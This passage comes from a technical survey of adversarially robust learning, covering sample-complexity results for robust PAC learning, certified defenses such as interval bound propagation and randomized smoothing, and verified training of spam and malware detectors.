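The example is highly artificial because each email must have more than 10⁸¹ variants for every filter to have its own flaws. With fewer variants, the d·log k bound applies and robust minimization works, although Montasser and colleagues note that a proper learner sometimes does need log k times as many examples.

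Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already observed in 2018 that adversarially trained neural networks could be much less robust on new images than on their training images, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar on both. Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that further training can lower the robust training loss while making the network less robust on new inputs, an effect called robust overfitting. The theorem rules out a general proof that low robust training error is enough for robustness on new inputs, but it does not explain these observations, since the constructed class looks nothing like a neural network.

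### Voting over resampled data

For the 300-email class, a majority vote of any three different filters blocks every variant, because each variant gets past at most one filter. A filter that blocks everything would also work, but the class does not contain one. The vote is improper because no single filter in the class behaves like it.

Montasser and colleagues showed in the same paper that improper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbation sets. Their learner runs the robust minimizer on every subset of the training data of a size proportional to d. It then selects a few of the resulting classifiers by boosting, which gives more weight to the perturbed variants that earlier selections got wrong. The final vote depends on only about d·d* of the training examples, where d* is the dual VC dimension, so the others can serve as a test. The learner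 needs about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and d* can be exponential in d. It also needs on the order of nᵈ training runs for n examples, which is a 48-digit number for 60,000 examples and d = 10.

Montasser fixed both problems in August 2026. The algorithm in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* is a form of bagging, a standard method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote:

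1. Choose a random whole number t from n/4 to n − 1, and keep only the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the robust minimizer on the drawn examples and store the classifier.
4. Repeat this O(d* + log(1/δ)) times, and label every new input by a majority vote of the stored classifiers.

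If the data are robustly realizable, the robust risk of the vote is O((d + log(1/δ))/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The dual VC dimension no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of training runs. These runs are also independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting must do them in sequence.

The vote works because classifiers trained on different samples make different mistakes. Let p(z) be the probability that a robust minimizer trained on a random sample mislabels the variant z. Suppose we choose one variant φ(x) of each input x before training. The robust minimizer labels every variant of its training examples correctly, including the chosen ones, so learning to label the chosen variants is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. By standard VC theory, the average of p(φ(x)) over new inputs is then at most roughly d/n. This holds for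 every choice of φ, including the one that picks the variant of each x with the highest p. Therefore, even the worst variant of most new inputs gets few wrong votes.

This argument does not bound the robust risk of the classifier from a single run. In the 300-email class, one filter can be open to attack on a quarter of new emails, though a second filter will not share its flaws.

The number of runs depends on d* because the vote has to be right about all the variants of an input at once. A few dozen runs would give a good estimate of p(z) for one variant. The dual VC dimension d* limits the number of ways variants can divide the runs into right and wrong, so O(d*) runs are enough to estimate p(z) to within 1/4 for every variant at the same time.

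### Why fewer runs can fail

Montasser also proved that a learner may need d* runs, however many examples it has. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner with fewer than d* runs has, for some robustly realizable distribution, robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

The case d = 1, where d* = 3, illustrates the idea with a very large class in which at most one filter is wrong about any given message. The learner does not know the filters in advance and can obtain them only by running the robust minimizer. Many filters fit the training data, so two runs are unlikely to return the correct one.

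Suppose the two runs return filters A and B, and A passes a new message that B blocks. The message could be spam that A mislabels or legitimate email that B mislabels. The learner cannot tell which, so it can only guess, and the attacker can submit such a message in place of almost any new input. With a third filter, the majority vote is always right because at most one of the three is wrong.

Ordinary learning has no such requirement, because a majority vote of three runs of an ordinary minimizer gives the best possible rate. The lower limit also applies only to learners that access the class through the minimizer alone. For linear filters, d* is about the same as d, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of features.

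### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent solution to the same problem in September 2026, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Their method, binomial bagging, runs the robust minimizer on every subset of the m training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting 2ᵐ classifiers. To find how often the vote fails on an example it did not train on, they remove each example i in turn, take the vote over the subsets of the rest, and check whether it mislabels some variant zᵢ of the removed example. Let q be the number of examples for which it does.

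They prove by counting that q is at most 60d if the data are robustly realizable:

1. If the vote without example i mislabels zᵢ, then so do at least half of the classifiers from subsets without i. Half of all subsets lack i, so at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ subsets give a classifier that mislabels zᵢ.
2. On average, a classifier therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q variants. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that mislabel q/5 or more of them.
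3. A class with VC dimension d can make at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q variants. So at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 2ᵐ/(16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. A classifier trained on example i is right about all its variants, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.
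5. It follows that 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d. The left-hand side grows much faster with q, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

A new example is equivalent to a training example that we left out, so the expected robust risk after training on m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10 and m = 60,000, this is just under 1%. Solving the last inequality directly for d = 10 gives q ≤ 348, which lowers the bound to about 0.6%.

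Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this average into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ by repeating the vote on the first t examples, with t ranging from about m/4 to m − 1, and taking a majority of the results. This requires O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, the same bound as Montasser's.

They go further in the agnostic case. Montasser's approach finds the largest part of the data that some classifier labels robustly and boosts the bagging algorithm on it, which costs extra logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead average the votes and use separate examples to choose how large a share of them an input needs for the label +1. If the best classifier in the class has robust risk R*, the robust risk of theirs exceeds R* by at most a constant times

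√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

If all constants are 1, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and R* = 2%, the excess with 60,000 examples is about 0.23 percentage points. For any R*, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) examples are enough for an excess of ε.

No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets. If each input's only variant is the input itself, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds. For particular perturbation sets, much less data may be enough. In an extreme case from Montasser and colleagues, the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can then be robust, so one example is enough to choose the label, even if the VC dimension is infinite.

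Schmidt and colleagues also found that, for data drawn from two overlapping clouds of points in n dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n. This is consistent with the rates, which describe the hardest distribution for each kind of learner, because these data are unusually easy for an ordinary learner. For robust learning, the general rate allows for more than √n/log n examples, since d is n + 1 for linear classifiers.

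Some classes allow a proper learner, which outputs a classifier from H instead of a vote. Suppose that for any collection of classifiers in H, some classifier in H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with the majority. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the defender can then use a proper learner with on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This does not help with the 300-email class, where the smallest possible k is the number of filters, which is more than 10⁸¹. The k is this large because a vote of all the filters has no flaws and at most one filter disagrees with it on any message, but every single filter has 100 flaws.

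### Voting over retraining loops

Both kinds of bagging use the robust minimizer as a black box. With robustly realizable data, any deterministic procedure can replace it if the procedure returns classifiers from a set with VC dimension d and leaves no training example open to attack. CycleRobust meets this condition because it retrains until a perfect attack oracle finds no successful attack in a full pass over the training data. A defender can run a separate CycleRobust loop on each resample and take a vote of the final classifiers, which has a robust risk of O(d/n). If the online learner inside the loop can return classifiers outside H, d is the VC dimension of the set of all classifiers it can return. For a perceptron, that is the set of half-spaces.

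A single CycleRobust loop has a guarantee on new inputs, but the number of examples it needs grows with the number of mistakes the learner can make. A perceptron with 30 features, inputs of length up to 10 and a margin of 0.1 can make up to 10,000 mistakes. With voting, the number of examples grows with the VC dimension instead, which is only 30 for half-spaces through the origin in this example. However, the defender has to run many loops, and each can still take up to 10,000 corrections. The voting method of 2021 could need exponentially many attack-oracle calls, but *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* reduces the total to a polynomial in d and d* times the Littlestone dimension.

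RAD can also serve as the robust minimizer if its oracle is perfect and its final classifier makes no errors on the augmented data. The classifier then labels every variant of the training emails correctly, because a new misclassified variant would have kept the loop running, and one already in the data would count as an error. RAD attacks only malicious emails, so the only variant of a benign email is the email itself. Under these conditions, a vote over RAD loops run on resampled emails has low robust risk on new emails. Li and colleagues did not prove this for RAD itself.

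The conditions fail if no classifier in the class is fully robust. The agnostic results require choosing the classifier with the fewest examples open to attack, but RAD counts every stored variant of an email separately, so it can choose a much worse classifier.

### Wrapping an ordinary learner

Montasser and colleagues showed in 2020 how a defender can use an ordinary learning algorithm to build a robust one. Their method works with any algorithm that PAC learns the class when there is no attacker, provided the defender can list every variant of every training example.

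The inner part of the method lists all the variants of a small set of examples, with their correct labels. It trains the ordinary learner on a random sample of the list, lowers the weight of the variants that the resulting classifier gets right, and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right about each variant, so their majority vote has no robust errors on the set. The method uses this vote in place of the robust minimizer.

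The outer part does the same for the whole training set, using the inner part as its learner. It samples variants but passes on the original emails they came from. This matters because the proof for new inputs treats the original emails as independent draws from the distribution, which the variants are not.

For m examples with at most |U| variants each, the method calls the ordinary learner O((log m + log|U|)² + log(1/δ)) times. With the paper's constants, 60,000 emails with 266 trillion variants each would require up to about 5,000 rounds in each part, or 25 million calls. The list of variants would have 16 quintillion entries, so the method is feasible only for much smaller perturbation sets. The number of examples it needs grows with d·d*² but does not depend on |U|.

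Some dependence on log|U| is unavoidable. An ordinary learner can return a classifier that is wrong on a fraction ε of its data. In the worst case, each call settles all but a fraction of about ε/2 of the variants still in doubt, so settling them all takes at least log|U|/log(2/ε) calls. For 266 trillion variants and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 11 calls, far below the method's 25 million.

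### Learning with tolerance

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) avoids the need for many runs by slightly weakening the goal. The attacker can move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to compete with how well the best classifier does under attacks of size up to (1 + γ)r. A defender who chose r by rough judgement loses little.

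If some classifier in the class withstands all the larger attacks, one run of the robust minimizer is enough. The defender trains against the larger attacks, then labels each new input z with the majority label that the classifier gives to points within γr of z. If an attacker moves x to z and this smoothed classifier mislabels z, the original classifier must mislabel at least half of the small ball around z, which lies entirely inside the large ball around x. An isolated flaw, such as the single variants in the 300-email class, therefore no longer causes an error.

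The proof uses this to replace each infinite perturbation set with a finite one. Because any flaw that matters takes up a certain share of the large ball, a finite set of points can be dense enough to hit every such flaw. With p features, the small ball is a share (γ/(1 + γ))ᵖ of the large one. For 30 features and γ = 0.5, that is only about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, but the number of examples depends only on its logarithm. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

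(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The bagging results need fewer examples and no tolerance, but many more training runs. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance, so the smoothing step is essential.

### What remains impractical

The proofs assume that the robust minimizer is exact. Step 4 of the counting proof fails if a classifier can be wrong about a variant of one of its own training examples. Adversarial training of neural networks only approximates a robust minimizer, and for some problems there may be no efficient method. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and colleagues, who found a problem that is easy to learn without an attacker but, under plausible assumptions, computationally intractable to learn robustly.

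A retraining loop can be an exact minimizer only if its attack oracle never misses an attack, and neither bagging theorem covers a vote over loops that miss attacks. Voting might still help if different loops miss different variants, but nobody has proved that it does.

Exact binomial bagging would require 2^60,000 training runs for 60,000 examples, one for each subset. A vote over randomly chosen subsets can replace the vote over all of them, but Hanneke and Shaeiri's version requires O(d* + log(m/δ)) subsets for each of about 45,000 values of t. Montasser's version draws t at random, so it requires only O(d* + log(1/δ)) runs in total.

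In any case, the bound is impractical for large networks. A network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension in the millions, so the bound of 60d/(m + 1) guarantees nothing until there are tens of millions of training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest a more modest use of their idea, which is to train several networks adversarially on random halves of the data and combine their predictions. Whether this reduces robust overfitting is an open question.

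## Certificates for individual inputs

Mu and Lim point out in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) that accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the share of inputs that are robust, because an attack search can miss attacks. Certificates provide a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Both conditions are necessary because a wrong label can also have a certificate.

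Accuracy under attack, the upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, can be far above certified accuracy, the lower limit. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained against PGD attacks had 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained for certification had 56.10% accuracy under attack and 55.99% certified accuracy. The PGD-trained network may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it.

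Ten images are a small sample. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a similar test on 500 images per dataset. The verifier certified 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, but 17.4% of the images from TinyImageNet, which contains photographs in 200 classes, at a radius of 1/255.

Other researchers estimate how often random changes to an input fool a classifier. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a classifier resists such a change. This bound is a much weaker guarantee than a certificate, because an attacker needs only one successful change and does not choose it at random.

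### Interval bounds on two neurons

A verifier replaces the attack oracle with a calculation that covers the whole perturbation set. For a malicious input, it computes a lower bound on the score across all variants the attacker could submit. If the bound is positive, no variant evades the classifier and the input is certified, so the verifier never certifies an unsafe input. If the bound is negative, an attack may exist or the bound may be too loose, so the verifier can fail to certify a safe input.

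The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose a malware detector has two features and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ − h₂.

A malicious file with features (2, 1) gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so it scores 2 and the detector blocks it. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.4, IBP works as follows:

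1. The features lie in the intervals x₁ ∈ [1.6, 2.4] and x₂ ∈ [0.6, 1.4].
2. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives x₁ + x₂ ∈ [2.2, 3.8]. Subtracting the highest x₂ from the lowest x₁, and the lowest x₂ from the highest x₁, gives x₁ − x₂ ∈ [0.2, 1.8].
3. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The score is lowest when h₁ is as low and h₂ as high as possible, so f ≥ 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4.

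The bound is positive, so no allowed change can make the detector miss this file. In general, a layer with weights W turns an interval of half-width r into one of half-width |W|·r (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). Calculating the bound takes little more than two ordinary passes through the network.

With changes of up to 0.6, the same steps give h₁ ∈ [1.8, 4.2] and h₂ ∈ [0, 2.2], so the bound is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 and the file has no certificate. Yet no attack exists, because the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.8. IBP's bound is too low because it treats the neurons as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 1.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 2.6, but a file has only one value of x₁.

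### Convex relaxations and exact verification

Wong and Kolter (2018) used a tighter bound that keeps the connection between neurons. If the input a of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they replace the exact equation h = max(0, a) with three linear conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of a and h. Minimizing the score over such regions is a linear program. The resulting minimum can be lower than the true minimum, because the solution may not correspond to any real input, but it is never higher.

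In the example with changes of up to 0.6, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. For the other neuron, l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, and therefore h₂ ≤ (11/12)·(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). The score is then at least

x₁ + x₂ − (11/12)·(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2),

which is lowest at x₁ = 1.4 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.7. This is positive, so the relaxation certifies a file that IBP could not.

Solving a linear program for every training example would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead used its dual, a related maximization problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound. They found a good solution with a calculation much like a backward pass, and trained networks to improve the resulting bound. On handwritten digits, they proved that one network's error could not exceed 5.8% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.1.

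A complete verifier finds the exact minimum by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂ in the example, then f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ < x₂, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.8. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.8. With k uncertain neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, although a verifier can skip those that a relaxation already proves safe. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier is the perfect attack oracle that CycleRobust requires.

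### Turning the bound into a training loss

A defender can also use the bound during training. The hinge loss of a malicious input with score f is max(0, 1 − f), which never increases as f increases. Evaluating the loss at a lower bound on f therefore gives an upper bound on the loss for every allowed variant of the input. With more than two classes, the verifier computes lower bounds on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score, and the same argument applies.

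For changes of up to 0.6, the worst score is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.2. IBP gives a loss of 1.4 and the convex relaxation gives 0.3, so neither underestimates the worst-case loss. An attack search that changes only x₁ would give a loss of 0, because the score stays at 2.

RAD's training loss bounds the adversarial risk only once the loop has stopped. The verified loss is an upper bound on that risk at every training step, provided the attacker stays within the perturbation set. Gradient descent can lower the verified loss directly, without storing any attacks.

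Smaller weights keep the intervals narrow, but they also make it harder for the network to separate the classes, which can make it less accurate. Suppose training changes the weight of h₂ in the detector from −1 to −0.5. For the malicious file, the IBP bound rises to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and the verified loss falls from 1.4 to 0.3. But the score of a harmless file with features (2, −1) rises from −2 to −0.5, so its hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.5.

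Networks trained with tighter relaxations usually perform worse than networks trained with IBP, even though tighter relaxations should do less harm. Mao and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the loss, which is less smooth with tighter bounds and can jump when the weights change slightly, making it hard to minimize.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack search underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so recent methods combine the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

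(1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(IBP loss).

In the example, with an exact attack search and α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9·0.2 + 0.1·1.4 = 0.32. This is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.2 than the 1.4 from IBP alone. Another method, SABR, finds an attack and applies IBP only to a small box around it. For example, a box of half-width 0.1 around the point (2, 0.5) gives a lower bound of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4.

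These mixed losses are not always upper bounds on the worst-case loss, because an attack outside the small box, or one that the search missed, can cause a higher loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that a classifier is robust, so the researchers run a complete verifier after training to obtain the certificates.

Two methods from 2026 also use a second network, the teacher, which is adversarially trained and accurate but hard to certify. De Palma trains the certifiable network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train it so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the originals, and add the IBP loss. The teacher's errors cannot invalidate a certificate, because the verifier examines only the certifiable network.

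### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For a 2025 conference paper, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one software library and tuned them all the same way. The table compares their benchmark results with two sets from 2026. Each cell gives the highest certified accuracy, followed by the same entry's accuracy on unaltered images, both in percent. The radius is the largest allowed change per pixel.

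| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Mao and colleagues | Melis and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 93.95 / 98.56 | 93.98 / 98.85 | 94.00 / 98.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 64.41 / 78.82 | 65.08 / 79.21 | 64.54 / 79.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 35.41 / 54.28 | 35.84 / 53.69 | 35.35 / 50.98 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 27.73 / 35.97 | 28.19 / 40.06 | 30.67 / 39.75 |

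All these networks use ReLU neurons. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images, De Palma reports 14.12% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and 28.62% accuracy on unaltered images.

The loss of accuracy from certification is clearest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a PGD-trained network had 78.71% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.93% under attack. The best certified network had almost the same robustness, and this robustness was proven, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 24 percentage points lower.

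Results at this radius have improved little. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reached 35.28% in the same benchmark, 0.13 points below the best newer method. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron, reached 40.39%, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius.

Differences of a point or less may come from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods with an automatic search and often improved on published results, especially for older methods. Like many researchers in this field, they tuned on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, so many published scores are probably too high.

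The choice of teacher and training setup may matter more. De Palma's method has a published certified accuracy of 64.60% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but it reached only 59.80% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and settings.

### Certificates for Euclidean distance

The scores above limit the change to each pixel separately. Other certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for this distance.

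If the score f has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance s changes the score by at most K·s, so no change shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network. In the two-neuron detector, each layer of weights stretches distances by at most √2 and the ReLUs do not stretch them, so K is at most 2. The malicious file scores 2, so its certified radius is 1. This radius is exact because the point (2, 0), at a distance of 1 from the file, scores 0.

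For deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far too high. Researchers therefore keep it at 1 by using layers that preserve distances, such as rotations. A certificate then takes only one pass through the network (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its largest network had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, had 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images.

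A perturbation with a radius of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The scores are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

A malicious file that has fooled the detector can also have a certificate. If the attacker moves the file from (2, 1) to (2, −1), its score becomes −2, and it has a certified radius of 1 as a harmless file. The detector's owner learns from this certificate that no change shorter than 1 flipped the label, but the attacker's change had length 2.

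### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It builds a smoothed classifier that returns the label the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input (Jin, Yi and Huang, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, 2025). The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every feature.

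Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard certificate in 2019. If the base classifier gives the winning label with probability p > ½, no change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, a base classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attack. If the boundary is a distance σ·a from the input, the noisy input falls on the correct side with probability p = Φ(a). Moving the input towards the boundary by r lowers this probability to Φ(a − r/σ), which reaches ½ when r = σ·a. The proof shows that, for any other base classifier with the same p, moving the input by r lowers the probability by at most this much.

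Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender samples the noise many times and uses a statistical lower limit on p. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931, which gives R = 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R is still only 1.91. Unlike certificates from IBP or a Lipschitz constant, each of these certificates also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 inputs there may be around ten false certificates.

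The base classifier has to recognize noisy inputs, so defenders usually train it on them. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial training. For each training input, they averaged the network's predicted probabilities over several noisy copies and used PGD to find a change that raised the loss of this average. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the altered input. This gave larger certified radii than training on noise alone. An imperfect attack search doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the certificate depends only on the finished classifier's votes.

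Gaussian noise makes little sense for the bytes of a program, since neighbouring byte values can mean unrelated things. RS-Del, a 2023 method by Huang, Marchant and colleagues, deletes random bytes instead. Suppose it deletes each byte with probability 0.995, and the base classifier labels 99% of the shortened copies malicious. If the attacker replaces r bytes, the deletions remove all of them with probability 0.995ʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The share of malicious votes is therefore at least

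0.99 − (1 − 0.995ʳ),

which stays above one half for up to 134 replaced bytes. The same limit holds for insertions and deletions. But malware authors can often add thousands of bytes without affecting how a program runs, and this certificate does not cover that.

DRSM, by Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), cuts the file into windows, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. An attacker who alters one continuous block no longer than a window can affect at most two windows. If 13 of 20 windows vote "malicious", at least 11 still do after the attack. DRSM uses no random noise, so its certificates hold with certainty.

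### Verified training for PDF malware

For malware, the perturbation set can follow the structure of a file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a detector that represents a PDF file as a tree of objects. Each feature is 1 if the file contains a particular path through the tree and 0 otherwise. The paper's robustness properties allow the attacker to insert or delete anything within a limited number of the 42 subtrees below the root.

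An attacker who changes only the subtree that holds the pages can set its 1,195 features in up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ ways. A verifier can cover them all by giving each of these features an interval from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used symbolic intervals, which express neurons as formulas in the input features and so retain some of the dependencies between neurons that plain IBP ignores.

"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" describes neural networks trained to minimize the verified loss and tested on 3,416 malicious files. The main model had an average certified accuracy of 92.27% over three properties and an ordinary accuracy of 99.74%. It blocked 0.56% of harmless files, while the best earlier detectors, which were easy to evade, blocked under 0.1%. In a scan of a million harmless files, the main model would raise about 5,600 false alarms and the earlier detectors fewer than 1,000.

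Chen and colleagues note that adversarial retraining without certificates had far higher false-positive rates in two earlier experiments, up to 85% for PDF files and 67% for Android apps. They kept their own rate low partly by choosing small perturbation sets, so the comparison does not show that verified training is better in itself.

The certificates do not cover larger changes, but the training still made some attacks that use them harder. One automated attack without these limits had to make up to 21 times as many changes to a file as it did against the other detectors.

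### Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples

A certified accuracy of 92% describes one set of test files. Next month's malware may come from a different distribution, and attackers can look for files that have no certificate. Chen, with a partly different team, therefore trained classifiers to satisfy global properties, which hold for every possible input. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define five types, including:

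- Monotonicity: raising a particular feature never lowers the score.
- Stability: changing a particular feature, by however much, changes the score by at most a constant c.
- High confidence: if the classifier gives an input a probability of at least, say, 0.98 of being malicious, changing features that are cheap to alter never makes the label benign.

A classifier cannot keep every input's label the same under small changes unless it gives all inputs the same label, because a chain of small changes can turn any input into any other. The high-confidence property avoids this problem by leaving inputs near the decision boundary unprotected.

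Their classifier is a collection of logical rules. Each rule has a condition and a value, and the score is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions hold. One example detects web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. It uses two features, whether the page runs WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many background threads it starts. More threads should never make a page look less suspicious. The training loop enforces this as follows:

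1. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. It finds that a WebAssembly page with one thread scores higher than the same page with three.
2. The program writes both scores in terms of the rule values. The page with one thread scores R₁ and the page with three scores R₂, so the violation is R₁ > R₂.
3. Training runs for one pass through the data under the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂. It uses a smoothed version of the rules, so that gradient descent can adjust them.
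4. The program turns the smoothed rules back into exact ones, and the verifier checks the property again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

A separate step adds new rules to improve accuracy, after which the loop repairs any violations they cause.

This method turns each counterexample into a constraint that training must satisfy, whereas RAD's final classifier may still get a counterexample wrong. The final check also covers all inputs, while RAD searches only variants of the training data.

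Chen and colleagues tested the method on mining pages and on spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. For spam accounts, they enforced five properties at once. Compared with ordinary boosted trees, the share of spam accounts that the classifier caught fell by 5.4%, and the share of legitimate accounts that it flagged rose by 0.1%. When they enforced only monotonicity, their classifiers matched or outperformed those from earlier specialized methods.

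Global properties are harder to enforce on neural networks. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, ART, that guarantees such properties if its training loss reaches zero. In its designers' experiments, the loss never reached zero.

A classifier can provably satisfy all three properties listed above and still be inaccurate, for example by giving every input the same score. Monotonicity also restricts the attacker in only one direction. The operator of a mining page cannot lower the page's score by starting more threads, but may still evade detection by starting fewer, which slows mining.

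## Modelled attackers and real ones

Apart from the limit on successful live attacks, every guarantee so far is for an attacker the defender has assumed. RAD's bound also holds against real attacks if the assumed ones always do at least as much damage, but the defender usually can't check this because the real attacks haven't happened yet.

If the defender of the word-count filter assumes that the spammer will remove at most six of the ten suspicious words, RAD ends with a threshold of 2. A spammer willing to remove eight words still fails because two remain, but one willing to remove nine gets through every time. The filter tolerates a small error about the attacker because the midway rule happened to set the threshold lower than necessary, but the proof does not guarantee this margin.

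### A misjudged cost function

Li and colleagues trained filters against one cost function and attacked them with another, using Enron emails and binary word features. The defender assumed that changing k words in an email costs the attacker exp(λ·√(k + 1)). In one test, the attacker's true cost was quadratic in the distance between the feature vectors. In another, the attacker could swap a word for an equivalent one at no cost. The paper describes RAD as robust to such errors in the assumed cost function, and Li and Vorobeychik report "considerable robustness" in the journal version.

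The quadratic cost is a mild test because, with yes-or-no features, both costs depend only on the number of changed words. For any given number, both attackers would pick the changes that lower the score most, so they can differ only in how many changes they make. Free swaps are a harder test because they let the attacker send emails that the defender's oracle would reject because their cost is too high. But even this attacker knows the filter's scores and searches for attacks the way the training oracle does, which a real spammer may not do.

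### Human evaders

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to stand in for spammers. In each task, a participant received one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to get an edited version past a naive Bayes filter with 500 word features, while staying close to the original. After each attempt, the participant learned whether the filter had blocked the email. Each task paid between $1 and $5, depending on the best score.

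The participants completed 482 tasks, and the ordinary filter blocked 77% of their submissions. Synonyms made up less than 3% of their edits, while changes of one or two characters made up over 45%. Some of these small changes were accidental, since many words differ by only a few letters. But more than 22% of the two-character changes produced a word not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling.

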